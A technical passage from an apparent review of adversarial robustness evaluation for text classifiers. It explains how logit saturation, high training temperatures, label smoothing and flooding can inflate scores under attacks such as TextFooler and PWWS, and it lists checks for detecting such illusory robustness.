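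Real training is less extreme. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and many use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They also tend to fine-tune encoders with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every gradient shrank at the same rate, Adam would largely cancel the shrinkage, so smaller gradients would do less to slow ordinary training too.

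Normalisation would still matter with Adam, because it changes how much each batch counts. If one review has a margin of 10 and another, misclassified, has a margin of −10, enlarging all the logits by a small fraction would lower the loss on the first very slightly and raise the loss on the second about 22,000 times as much. In ordinary training, a single confident mistake can outweigh thousands of correct answers and keep the logits from growing.

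Normalising each batch's gradient removes most of that advantage. If the model misclassifies 1% of its training reviews and sees them in batches of eight, about 92% of batches contain no mistakes. Each of those batches now produces a full-length gradient, which can enlarge the logits, and only the other 8% contain a mistake to bring the logits back down. The model therefore makes about as many mistakes as before but is almost certain of all its answers, as in the experiment.

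If this explanation is right, the logits should keep growing as training continues and grow faster when the model fits its training data more closely. Recording the average margin after each epoch, with and without normalisation, would test both predictions.

### Stronger perturbations during training

The inflation in DDi-AT's score also depends on the number of PGD steps per training example. With three steps, the setting behind the results above, accuracy under PWWS falls from 61.1% to 23.1% after correction. With seven steps, Raina and colleagues found that it falls only from 40.1% to 31.2%. Going from three steps to seven therefore reduces the illusory part from 38 points to about 9 and raises the corrected accuracy by about 8 points.

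Without correction, the seven-step model looks far worse than the three-step model, although it is more robust to PWWS. Its corrected score is also 4.5 points higher than the best standard recipe, PGD without normalisation. A developer who used uncorrected accuracy under attack to choose between three and seven steps would pick the less robust model. Inflated scores can therefore mislead people when they design a defence as well as when they compare defences.

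This result fits the logit-growth explanation. Stronger perturbations make the model wrong more often during training, so more batches contain mistakes that discourage large logits. Training on more harmful perturbations would also explain the higher corrected score.

Normalisation may also weaken the defence, because a saturated model gives PGD poor gradients. The corrected results for PGD weakly support this. Under TextFooler, PGD is 2.1 points ahead of standard training without normalisation, but 1.1 points behind when both use normalised gradients. Differences of this size over three runs could be chance, but PGD's gain under PWWS also shrinks, from 6.3 points to 3.8.

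### Repeated figures in the results

One of the before-and-after pairs is unreliable. The corrected results for ASCC with normalisation are identical to the uncorrected results for ASCC without it: 33.61% under BAE, 15.13% under TextFooler, 23.50% under PWWS and 26.80% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unedited reviews is 87.77% for both, and the standard deviations also match.

One set of ASCC figures is probably a copy of the other, because separately trained models would almost never agree this closely. Even if the normalised ASCC models were only rescaled versions of the ordinary ones, correction should not reproduce every figure, since it didn't for the rescaled standard classifier under PWWS or DeepWordBug.

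The same thing happens with FreeLB and augmentation. In a later comparison of training temperatures, Raina and colleagues list corrected results for both methods with normalisation, but these are identical to the uncorrected results without it. In the same experiments, the starting points for BERT and RoBERTa are labelled as normalised training but repeat the figures for the ordinary classifiers. This seems to be a labelling error.

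The corrected figures for models trained without normalisation contain a smaller anomaly. Wang and Lin give the size of the same test set as 1,066 reviews, so one review changes the average over three runs (3,198 reviews) by 0.03 percentage points. Under TextFooler, correction supposedly moved standard training from 17.82% to 17.80%, PGD from 19.92% to 19.90% and FreeLB from 19.51% to 19.50%. Each change is smaller than one review would produce. Unless the corrected runs used a different number of reviews, these figures can't be simple averages of the results.

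Neither problem overturns the main finding. Standard training, PGD and DDi-AT each have separate corrected results with normalisation, and all three lose between 28 and 40 points under TextFooler. The evidence that normalised ASCC behaves the same way is much weaker, because its corrected score may never have been measured separately. Models trained without normalisation should show little or no change if few reviews are saturated, by the argument that temperature doesn't affect TextFooler on two classes. Standard training's mean confidence of 97% is consistent with few reviews being saturated.

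### Other encoders and datasets

DDi-AT also produced high uncorrected scores with RoBERTa and BERT, and on news articles. The table compares its accuracy under TextFooler with that of the standard classifier and its overconfident copy.

| Encoder and dataset | Standard | Overconfident copy | DDi-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, film reviews | 17.8% | 54.4% | 56.5% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 17.0% | 53.6% | 50.8% |
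| BERT, film reviews | 21.0% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 31.6% | 84.8% | 88.1% |

In every row, DDi-AT scores within 3.3 points of a copy with no real improvement. Overconfidence alone could therefore explain nearly all of its apparent gain, but a correction confirms this only for the DeBERTa film-review result.

Adversarial training without normalisation did much better on AG News than on film reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 33.9% with augmentation, 44.1% with FreeLB, 45.9% with PGD and 49.8% with ASCC. Under PWWS, PGD raised accuracy from 42.3% to 59.6%. These gains are uncorrected but probably mostly real, because the same methods showed no inflation on film reviews. However, with four classes, a change in temperature can affect the search even without rounding.

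On AG News, standard training with normalisation had corrected scores of 29.5% under TextFooler and 43.0% under PWWS. These are close to the ordinary classifier's 31.6% and 42.3%, so normalisation doesn't seem to have made the model much more robust there either.

The results are least encouraging on the Twitter emotion messages. After correction, accuracy under TextFooler was 5.8% with standard training and between 4.6% and 4.9% with PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and augmentation. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so none of the four methods clearly helped or hurt. Against other attacks, ASCC gained 4.5 points under BAE, and augmentation raised accuracy from 8.3% to 29.5% under DeepWordBug, the attack it was trained on. Some of these rows may be mislabelled, as in the film-review results, but that matters less here because a mislabelled row would contain results from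 a model trained without normalisation, and those results should not be inflated.

The real gain depends heavily on the dataset. Under TextFooler, PGD adds about 14 points on news articles, 2 on film reviews and none on emotion messages.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of normalised models before and after correction, but later work provides a separate check on how much standard adversarial training achieves.

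In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin trained three encoders with PGD, using the same number of steps and maximum perturbation length as Raina and colleagues. They used both TextFooler and TextBugger, which combines typing errors and word substitutions, to attack all 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, another set of film reviews.

| Encoder | TextFooler, no defence | TextFooler, PGD | TextBugger, no defence | TextBugger, PGD |
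|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.6% | 8.7% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | 7.8% | 8.8% | 31.5% | 34.2% |
| DeBERTa | 8.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

The gains under TextFooler range from 0.2 to 2.1 points, consistent with the 2.1 points that PGD gained on Rotten Tomatoes without normalisation. Under TextBugger, PGD helped BERT by 6 points and made DeBERTa slightly worse. None of these scores shows the large jump that normalisation produced, so there is no sign that overconfidence inflated them.

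Wang and Lin discuss illusory robustness and cite the 2024 study, but their metrics don't include confidence and the procedure they describe has no temperature correction. They report the average number of queries an attack needs and treat a higher number as a sign of a stronger model. But an attack can also use more queries because its search has lost the signal that guides it, so a high number doesn't prove that a model is robust.

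*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that give a text a score instead of a label. Some of these models find or rank search results, while reward models rate a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack succeeds if, for example, it edits an irrelevant passage until that passage ranks first. The attacker reads the score directly, so the softmax saturation that stalls TextFooler doesn't arise. This matters for the search models that compare embeddings, because Tamber and colleagues train them with a softmax temperature of 0.01. If an attack used those softmax probabilities, they could saturate once the relevant passage scored only 0.17 higher than the irrelevant one.

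In one study, models trained against one kind of attack, such as PGD perturbations, HotFlip's token swaps or inserted sentences, often gained little protection against other kinds. Combining complementary training methods worked better than using any of them alone. These results are evidence that adversarial training can produce real gains on related tasks, but the study didn't test whether miscalibration inflates the robustness scores of text classifiers.

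Tamber and colleagues also found that reducing an attack's search budget can make a model look more robust than it is. Their main attacks keep 16 partly edited texts at a time, test 256 candidates per step and continue for up to 512 steps. Temperature correction would not fix the overestimate from a smaller budget, because the attack's signal is intact and the search stops too early.

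## Training methods that change confidence: high temperature, label smoothing and flooding

Adversarial training changes the texts or embeddings that a model learns from, while some other defences change the loss function and add much less training time. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, RoBERTa took 6.3 times as long to train on SST-2 with PGD adversarial training as with ordinary training, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times as long with a high training temperature, label smoothing or flooding. These three changes to the loss also directly affect how confident the model becomes, so an attack guided by confidence can give a misleading measure of its robustness.

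### How a high training temperature enlarges the logits

To train at a temperature of $T$, a developer divides the logits by $T$ inside the training loss, then removes the division at inference. Raina and colleagues propose this as a defence, and it resembles defensive distillation without the second network.

With two classes, the model can make the training loss small only by making the margin large compared with $T$. To reach 95% confidence during training, it needs a margin of about $2.9T$, which is 2.9 at a temperature of 1, 29 at 10 and 589 at 200. Once the developer removes the temperature, any margin above about 17 gives a 32-bit probability of exactly 1. A training temperature of 6 is therefore enough to saturate the probability for a review on which the model reached 95% confidence during training. A short fine-tuning run may end before the logits grow enough to make the loss small,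 but Raina and colleagues found that the range of the logits increased substantially at a temperature of 100.

High-temperature training makes the classifier overconfident by enlarging its logits, but it also changes how much each text influences training. A text's influence is proportional to $(1-p)/T$, where $p$ is the true class's probability during training. At a temperature of 1, a misclassified review with a margin of −4 has 55 times as much influence as a correctly classified one with a margin of 4. At a temperature of 200, it has only 2% more. Until the margins reach the hundreds, raising a margin that is already positive reduces the loss almost as much as raising a negative one by the same amount. The classifier may therefore make different decisions from an ordinary one, and those decisions could be more or less robust, so temperature correction may not bring back the ordinary score.

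### Results on film reviews

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, with normalised gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The corrections use a temperature fitted to clean texts.

| Training temperature | Correction | Unedited reviews | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 88.6 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 32.4 |
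| 200 | No | 87.6 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 67.2 | 38.9 |
| 200 | Yes | 87.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 35.8 |

Without correction, the high temperature seems to add 38 percentage points under TextFooler, but only 8 remain after correction. That is still more than the 4.5 points augmentation added, and accuracy on unedited reviews falls by only 1 point. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. It also relies on likelihood fitting alone, and a direct search for the most harmful temperature might lower the score a little further.

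Normalised gradients don't explain the remaining gain. When Raina and colleagues left them out, the corrected TextFooler score at a temperature of 200 was almost the same, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell to 85.1%.

Adding adversarial training to high-temperature training made little further difference. At a temperature of 200, corrected accuracy under TextFooler was 24.6% with PGD, 25.2% with FreeLB, 26.9% with augmentation and 27.4% with ASCC, against 26.8% with no adversarial training. Raina and colleagues still describe the methods as complementary, because each adversarial training method scored higher against unfamiliar attacks when they raised its temperature.

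They also tested the high-temperature model on texts that had fooled the ordinary classifier. It labelled 46.9% of the TextFooler texts correctly, which they take as a sign that a transfer attack can't undo the gain. This is weak evidence, because DDi-AT labelled 52.5% correctly in the same kind of test, though its corrected gain was only half a point.

### Results on other encoders and datasets

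The benefit varies a lot between tasks. The table gives corrected accuracy under TextFooler in per cent. The encoder is DeBERTa unless otherwise noted.

| Task | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 18.8 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 17.0 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 21.0 | 25.9 | 27.1 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 5.4 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Question answering | 20.7 | 18.9 | 23.0 |
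| Paraphrase | 38.8 | 43.9 | 35.6 |
| Twitter emotions | 6.5 | 6.4 (T = 20) | 7.6 |
| AG News, 10,000 training articles | 32.3 | 38.3 | 30.3 |
| AG News, full training set | 29.5 | 23.5 (T = 20) | not reported |

On film reviews, all three encoders gain 4 to 5 points at a temperature of 10. On the paraphrase task, the score rises about 5 points at 10 but falls to 31.9% at 50, well below ordinary training. Scores on that task vary by 4 to 8 points between runs, so how they change with temperature is uncertain. A developer who picked the best temperature after seeing these scores would also slightly overestimate the benefit.

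On the Twitter messages, a temperature of 20 gives almost no benefit. Accuracy under attack is 6.4%, compared with 6.5% for the matching classifier, which also uses normalised gradients but has a temperature of 1. In one comparison, Raina and colleagues instead use the 5.8% scored by standard training without normalised gradients, which makes the 6.4% look like a small gain. A temperature of 200 raises accuracy under attack to 11.8%, but accuracy on unedited messages falls from 92.7% to 85.7%.

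On the full AG News training set, a high temperature makes the model less robust. At a temperature of 20, accuracy drops under all four attacks, by 6 points under TextFooler, 5 under PWWS, 4 to 5 under DeepWordBug and 2 under BAE. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the 96,000 articles, the same temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler by 6 points. They don't explain the reversal. The amount of training data can't be the whole reason, because accuracy still rose by 2 to 3 points at temperatures of 50 and 100 on the question-answering task, which has 105,000 training examples.

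### Larger logits don't mean a more distant boundary

Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training works by increasing the margin between the model's logits, so an attack has to move them further to change the label. Their evidence is a plot showing that the gap between the largest and smallest logits on unedited film reviews is much wider after training at a temperature of 100.

A wider margin protects the model only if the effect of edits on the logits doesn't grow in the same proportion. In the earlier example, a review has a margin of 4, and four synonym swaps reduce it to 3, 2, 1 and −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 200 gives a margin of 800, and the same swaps reduce it to 600, 400, 200 and −100. The label still flips at the fourth swap, so the model is no more robust.

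The number of swaps an attack needs depends on the margin divided by the effect of each swap. If training made the margin 200 times larger but each swap's effect only 100 times larger, an attack would need about twice as many swaps. The plot can't show whether this happened, because it includes only unedited reviews. An evaluator could find out by recording how far each swap moves the margin in both models, as a fraction of the review's starting margin.

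The 8 points that remain after correction suggest that something besides scale changed. Easy and difficult texts may have influenced training more equally. Raina and colleagues also mention flatter loss surfaces, which earlier work had linked to robustness in image models, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

### The 2025 defence benchmark

Wang and Lin rank high-temperature training and their own variant of it above every other defence they tested. They used a temperature of 10 for all tasks. On the same film reviews, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, while its accuracy on unedited reviews barely changed (90.7% to 90.3%). No other defence they tested raised DeBERTa's accuracy under the attack above 18% on this dataset.

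| Study | Accuracy under TextFooler, T = 1 | Accuracy under TextFooler, T = 10 | Temperature correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | 18.8% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Wang and Lin | 9.9% | 47.8% | None described |

The gain is 38 points in one study and 4 in the other. Wang and Lin name a newer checkpoint, DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million parameters, whereas Raina and colleagues list a DeBERTa model with 110 million. Wang and Lin also trained for four epochs and chose among three learning rates, and their undefended classifier was much easier to attack. Because of these differences, we can't simply subtract one gain from the other, but the differences seem unlikely to make the same temperature almost nine times as effective.

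Saturation would explain the difference more easily. Wang and Lin ran TextFooler at its default settings and describe no temperature correction. If their model learned to classify a review with 95% confidence at a temperature of 10, its logit margin on that review would be about 29 at test time, far into the range where TextFooler rejects useful swaps. Their 47.8% is also close to the uncorrected 47.2% that DeBERTa scored when normalised gradients had made it overconfident.

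Two other results in the benchmark fit this explanation. One comes from BGE-M3, a larger embedding model that Wang and Lin attacked with TextBugger on SST-2. Label smoothing raised its accuracy under attack from 38.0% to 47.9%, while the average number of queries rose only from 43 to 46. High-temperature training raised accuracy under attack to 57.9%, but the average number of queries rose to 105. A stalled attack could cause this larger increase because it keeps returning to the original text. A candidate with one changed word passes the attack's similarity checks more easily than one that adds to several earlier edits, so the attack would have more candidates left to query.

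The other result comes from multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where high-temperature training raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by only 1.2 points, from 58.0% to 59.2%. TextFooler averaged 16 queries per question, so it had few chances to combine edits, and saturation matters less to an attack that relies on single edits.

Most of the 38-point gain is therefore probably illusory, if Wang and Lin removed the temperature before the attack. They call the method training-time temperature scaling, which implies that they did. If they had left the logits divided by 10, TextFooler would have received ordinary probabilities and the gain would need another explanation. Their released code, AdvBench4Text, should show whether they removed it. An evaluator could also measure the effect by dividing the trained model's logits by 10 and running TextFooler again.

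Wang and Lin give nearly the opposite account, attributing the scores to softer predictions, which they say correct the overconfidence that causes illusory robustness. But the predictions are softer only inside the training loss. After the developer removes the temperature, the model is far more confident than an ordinary one.

### The entropy-based variant

Wang and Lin's own method, TTSO++, adjusts the temperature for each text according to how uncertain the model is:

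$$T=10+0.5\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the model is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the maximum is $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the temperature can only vary between 10 and about 10.35. Even with five classes, it can't exceed 10.81. Wang and Lin introduce the adjustment as a way to apply a lower temperature to uncertain predictions, but the formula applies a higher one.

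TTSO++ nevertheless beat the fixed temperature under TextFooler in all twelve combinations of encoder and classification dataset, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. A 3.5% change in temperature seems too small to explain the improvement. Another possible reason is that Wang and Lin's search picked different learning rates for the two methods, which could have left the logits at different sizes and so changed the uncorrected scores. They don't report how much the scores varied between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage is chance.

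### High-temperature training on images

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report an even larger effect on image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures, then attacked it with 20-step PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Training temperature | Unedited images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner attack |
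|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The jump between temperatures of 10 and 30 is roughly where we would expect it if vanishing gradients caused it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero when the margin reaches roughly 87 to 104. An image that the model learns to classify with 99.5% confidence during training has a margin of about 53 at a temperature of 10, which is below that range, and about 159 at a temperature of 30, which is above it.

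Xuan and colleagues ran both attacks at a temperature of 1 and argue that this keeps the attack's gradients from weakening. On a model trained at a temperature of 100, it weakens them, because the logits stay large enough to saturate the softmax. The Carlini-Wagner results are less extreme but still hard to interpret, because the attack missed many adversarial images even without a defence. It left the undefended model with 19.2% accuracy, while PGD reduced accuracy to zero.

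They didn't test a scale-free attack. They discuss Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio but set it aside because it focuses on the strongest wrong class, which they regard as a form of targeted attack (one that aims for a particular wrong label). They acknowledge that their models don't resist targeted attacks. This undermines the 94.3% figure, because an image pushed into any chosen wrong class is also misclassified.

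Their explanation is that high-temperature training places an image's features at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, which leaves an untargeted attack without a clear direction. This might be part of the reason when there are ten classes, but it can't apply to a film-review classifier, which has only one wrong class.

Xuan and colleagues also combined a high temperature with adversarial training. They divided the logits by the temperature in the loss on unedited images, but left the loss on adversarial images at a temperature of 1. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2% at a temperature of 70. This smaller gain is more plausible, because very large logits would produce a very large loss for any mistake on an adversarial image. Confirming it would still require a scale-free attack.

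### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the model to be less than certain. With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for the true class falls from 1 to $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$, and each wrong class gets $\alpha/K$. With two classes and $\alpha=0.45$, the target for the true class is 0.775.

*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, by Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), tests whether label smoothing makes text classifiers harder to attack. They fine-tuned BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, with and without smoothing, and attacked a random sample of 1,000 test texts per dataset. Besides TextFooler and BAE, they used SemAttack, a white-box attack that searches embedding space for word changes. The table gives BERT's attack success rates in per cent, without smoothing and with $\alpha=0.45$. Lower rates mean a more robust model.

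| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (2 classes) | 92.5 → 92.0 | 62.1 → 61.2 | 83.2 → 76.3 |
| SST-2 film reviews (2 classes) | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews (2 classes) | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| SNLI sentence pairs (3 classes) | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 |
| AG News (4 classes) | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 |

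Accuracy on unedited texts stayed within 0.7 points of its original value. The gains under TextFooler and BAE ranged from almost nothing on Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI to 11 or 12 points on AG News. Milder smoothing, with $\alpha=0.1$, kept most of the AG News gain but left TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 at 94.4%. Smoothing made ALBERT, another relative of BERT, more vulnerable to BAE on SST-2, raising the attack's success rate from 60.2% to 65.0%.

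On two-class tasks, smoothing this strong can hardly create illusory robustness against TextFooler or BAE. The loss for a two-class text is lowest at a margin of

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\alpha/2}{\alpha/2}$$

which is 2.9 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.2 for $\alpha=0.45$. A larger margin makes the loss rise again. With $\alpha=0.1$, a margin of 17.3 would give a loss of 0.87, compared with a minimum of 0.20, so training discourages saturation. The target margin itself would reach 17.3 only if $\alpha$ were about 0.00000006. Nor does smoothing come anywhere near the extreme underconfidence that hides useful edits, since a probability near 0.775 still leaves room for millions of distinguishable values on either side.

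TextFooler and BAE only compare probabilities, so on two classes they get as clear a signal from a smoothed model as from an ordinary one. The gains on SST-2 and Yelp must therefore come from changes in the model's decisions or from chance. This argument doesn't apply to AG News or SNLI, because with three or more classes a change in confidence can alter which edit the attack selects. Those results therefore need temperature correction.

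The SemAttack results are more suspicious. On Yelp, label smoothing lowered SemAttack's success rate by 57 points and TextFooler's by only 6. An attack that uses the model's gradients, as SemAttack does, is normally at least as effective as one that uses only its output probabilities, as TextFooler does. When a white-box attack falls this far behind, it is a common sign of gradient masking. The two attacks allow different edits, but both succeeded on more than 93% of reviews before smoothing.

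SemAttack follows an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner that rewards a wrong label and penalises large changes. Label smoothing shrinks the logits, which may have made the reward too weak relative to the penalty. Rerunning SemAttack with a smaller penalty would test this. Without that test, the SemAttack figures are poor evidence of how much robustness label smoothing adds.

Yang and colleagues also found that smoothed models were less confident when an attack succeeded. On SST-2, BERT's average confidence in its wrong answers to TextFooler texts fell from 78.4% to 63.6%. Smoothing trains the model towards only 77.5% confidence in correct answers, so such a drop is likely whether or not the model has become better at recognising doubtful texts.

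Wang and Lin measured larger gains from label smoothing on Rotten Tomatoes than Yang and colleagues did. In Wang and Lin's tests, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 3.9% to 13.6%, whereas Yang and colleagues' success rates correspond to a rise from about 6.3% to 6.7%. Saturation can't explain the disagreement on a two-class task. Wang and Lin searched for the best smoothing factor between 0.1 and 0.5 and also tuned the learning rate, which may have increased their gains. Neither study reports how much its results vary between runs.

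### Flooding

Flooding stops the training loss from getting too close to zero. The developer chooses a flood level $b$ and minimises

$$|L-b|+b$$

where $L$ is the average loss on a batch. Above the flood level, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the sign of the gradient reverses, and the update pushes the loss back up. With $b=0.1$, a model with equal confidence on every training text would settle at about 90%. Like label smoothing, flooding therefore discourages very large logits, but it controls only the batch average, so individual texts can still have large margins.

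Flooding-X, a version of flooding for text classifiers, appeared in 2022 as a defence against adversarial attacks. The benefit has been hard to reproduce. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy under TextFooler when Wang and Lin added Flooding-X to ordinary training.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.3 |
| SST-2 | +5.1 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
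| Paraphrase | +5.2 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Scientific entailment | +5.2 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

Flooding helped BERT on all four datasets, but it helped the newer encoders little and often lowered their accuracy. Wang and Lin conclude that flooding performs poorly and cite a 2023 study by Zhu and Rao that also found it ineffective against adversarial attacks. They suggest that keeping the loss high prevents the model from learning detailed decision boundaries, and that flooding treats all texts alike instead of concentrating on vulnerable ones. They didn't test either suggestion separately, and neither explains why BERT benefited.

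### Whether better calibration brings robustness

Several of these papers draw on the broader idea that a better-calibrated model is harder to attack. Calibration alone can't have this effect, because fitting a temperature after training improves calibration without changing any decisions. It could still be true that training methods that improve calibration also tend to produce more robust decisions.

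The text results don't follow that pattern. Training a film-review classifier at a temperature of 200 makes it extremely overconfident, yet it is somewhat more robust after correction. Label smoothing with $\alpha=0.45$ pushes a model towards underconfidence. A BERT classifier that matched the smoothed labels on SST-2 would be about 77.5% confident while getting 92% of reviews right, yet smoothing still made TextFooler and BAE less successful on that dataset.

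Much of the evidence for a connection between calibration and adversarial robustness comes from images. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Qin, Wang and colleagues measured how far an attack had to change each test image to alter its predicted label. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by this distance and calculated the ECE of each. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the most easily attacked images had the worst calibration, mainly because the model was overconfident about them. ImageNet showed the same general trend, except that the most vulnerable group was relatively well calibrated.

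This pattern holds among the images that one model classifies, so it doesn't establish that better-calibrated models are more robust. Images near a decision boundary are easy to attack and easy to misclassify, so a model that is confident about nearly everything will be most overconfident on them. Qin and colleagues improved calibration by softening the training labels most for easily attacked images. Their results support using robustness to improve calibration, but not using calibration to improve robustness.

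Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) provide better evidence in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*. They compared an ordinary image classifier with an adversarially trained one and found that the robust model was less confident when it was wrong. They then trained robust models on softer labels, made by mixing the correct label with predictions from a copy of the model that used a running average of its weights. They softened those predictions with a temperature that started high and fell during training.

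Wu and colleagues evaluated the models with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, which includes one based on the difference of logits ratio, so saturated logits are unlikely to explain the gains. At the best checkpoint from each training run, accuracy under attack rose from 48.8% to 50.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.0% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. At the end of training, the CIFAR-10 gain was 4 points, because softer labels also reduced the loss of robustness that can occur when adversarial training runs too long. These results suggest that softer labels can add a little real robustness to adversarial training. They don't isolate calibration as the cause, since the new labels also contain information about which classes resemble one another.

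Softer labels can also make a model look robust when it isn't. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, combined label smoothing with a weak form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they added large random noise and then took a single gradient step. Without smoothing, PGD reduced the model's accuracy to zero. As they increased the smoothing, accuracy under PGD rose to about 75%.

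Naseer and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. They argue that smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images, so PGD can't find a useful direction even though harmful changes exist a little further away. This can happen without large logits, since the target probability for the correct class was only 0.25 at the strongest setting. The masking became much weaker when they used ten steps of adversarial training instead of one. Dividing the logits by a temperature might not expose this masking, because it can't restore a slope that the model has flattened. Their attack instead takes directions from a second model whose gradients are still informative.

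## Checks to run before reporting a robustness figure

A developer can make a classifier overconfident without meaning to, so every robustness figure needs checking, even for defences that aren't designed to change confidence. The table lists six checks in the order an evaluator should run them. Checks 1 to 3 need the classifier's logits, but the others can be run with labels alone.

| Check | Problem it detects | Extra cost |
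|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspect probabilities and margins | Saturation, extreme underconfidence | One pass over the test texts |
| 2. Score edits by logit margin | Useful edits lost to rounding | One attack run |
| 3. Sweep the temperature | Rounding, and misdirected searches with three or more classes | One attack run per temperature |
| 4. Run a label-only attack | Any fault in the probabilities | Roughly 50 to 1,000 queries per text |
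| 5. Transfer texts from another model | Failed searches of any kind | One attack on the other model, then one query per text |
| 6. Raise the edit and query limits | Searches that stall or stop early | One attack run per limit |

### Inspecting the probabilities

The evaluator first saves the logits for every clean test text and for the last text each attack reached, whether or not the attack succeeded. Two measurements on the clean texts reveal most problems with the scale of the logits: the share of correctly classified texts whose true-class probability is exactly 1 in the number format the attack receives, and the number of distinct probabilities across the test set. A thousand reviews should produce hundreds of different values, but a saturated or extremely underconfident classifier repeats a few values many times.

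With two classes, the share of saturated texts also limits how much saturation can have inflated the result. TextFooler accepts only edits that lower the true class's probability, so a review that starts below the rounding threshold stays below it. If 3% of reviews are saturated, the inflation can't be much more than 3 percentage points. For 32-bit probabilities, a cautious evaluator would count reviews as saturated above a margin of 12 instead of 17. At 12, the probability is about 100 rounding steps below 1, so even fairly small improvements change it.

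A more direct test is to record in the attack's log, for each word, whether the best substitute gives exactly the same score as the current text. Such ties are rare on an ordinary classifier and common on a saturated one, where many failed attacks end with the original text unchanged. For gradient-based attacks, the equivalent is the share of gradient entries equal to zero, which Croce and Hein plotted against the scale of the logits.

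### Why ECE is a poor alarm

Expected calibration error seems the natural way to look for miscalibration, but it can miss the overconfidence that stalls an attack. If $\bar a$ is accuracy and $\bar c$ is mean confidence on the same texts, then

$$|\bar c-\bar a|\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;(1-\bar a)+(1-\bar c)$$

The lower bound holds because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when we compare the overall averages, but not when we compute ECE. The upper bound holds because the gap between two numbers below 1 can't exceed the sum of their distances from 1.

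Raina and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.0% and a mean confidence of 97.1% for their ordinary film-review classifier, so its ECE must lie between about 8% and 14%. For the overconfident copy, with a mean confidence of 99.98%, the lower and upper bounds are both about 11%. Making the classifier overconfident tripled its accuracy under TextFooler, but its ECE changed by at most about 3 points and may have fallen.

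Raina and colleagues instead list an ECE of 48.8% for the ordinary classifier and 51.3% for the overconfident copy. For these two models, a DDi-AT model and two models after temperature correction, the listed ECE is between 47.5 and 48.7 points below the mean confidence. This suggests that the software compared confidence with something true of about half the reviews, such as having a positive label, when it should have used the share of correct predictions.

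Even when calculated correctly, ECE becomes less useful as accuracy rises. A classifier that is right 99% of the time and always certain has an ECE of only 1%, although all its probabilities are saturated. ECE does detect extreme underconfidence in an accurate model. Raina and colleagues calculated an ECE of about 39% for the underconfident copy, working by hand because the standard software failed when every confidence was close to 50%.

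### Scoring edits by margin

The simplest way to restore the attack's signal is to replace probabilities with logits. Instead of one minus the true class's probability, the evaluator uses the largest wrong logit minus the true logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. A 32-bit logit has about seven significant digits whether it is 0.004 or 4,000, so rounding loses very little information even at an extreme temperature. The rerun takes about as much compute as the original attack. With two classes, TextFooler should then find the same adversarial examples it would have found using probabilities in exact arithmetic, so any drop in accuracy under attack measures how much rounding had inflated the original figure.

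For PWWS, the evaluator should keep probabilities and change the temperature rather than switch to margin scores. PWWS multiplies each word's weight by the score of its best synonym, and margin scores are negative until the label flips. Multiplying a negative score by a larger weight makes it more negative, which moves an important word down the ranking.

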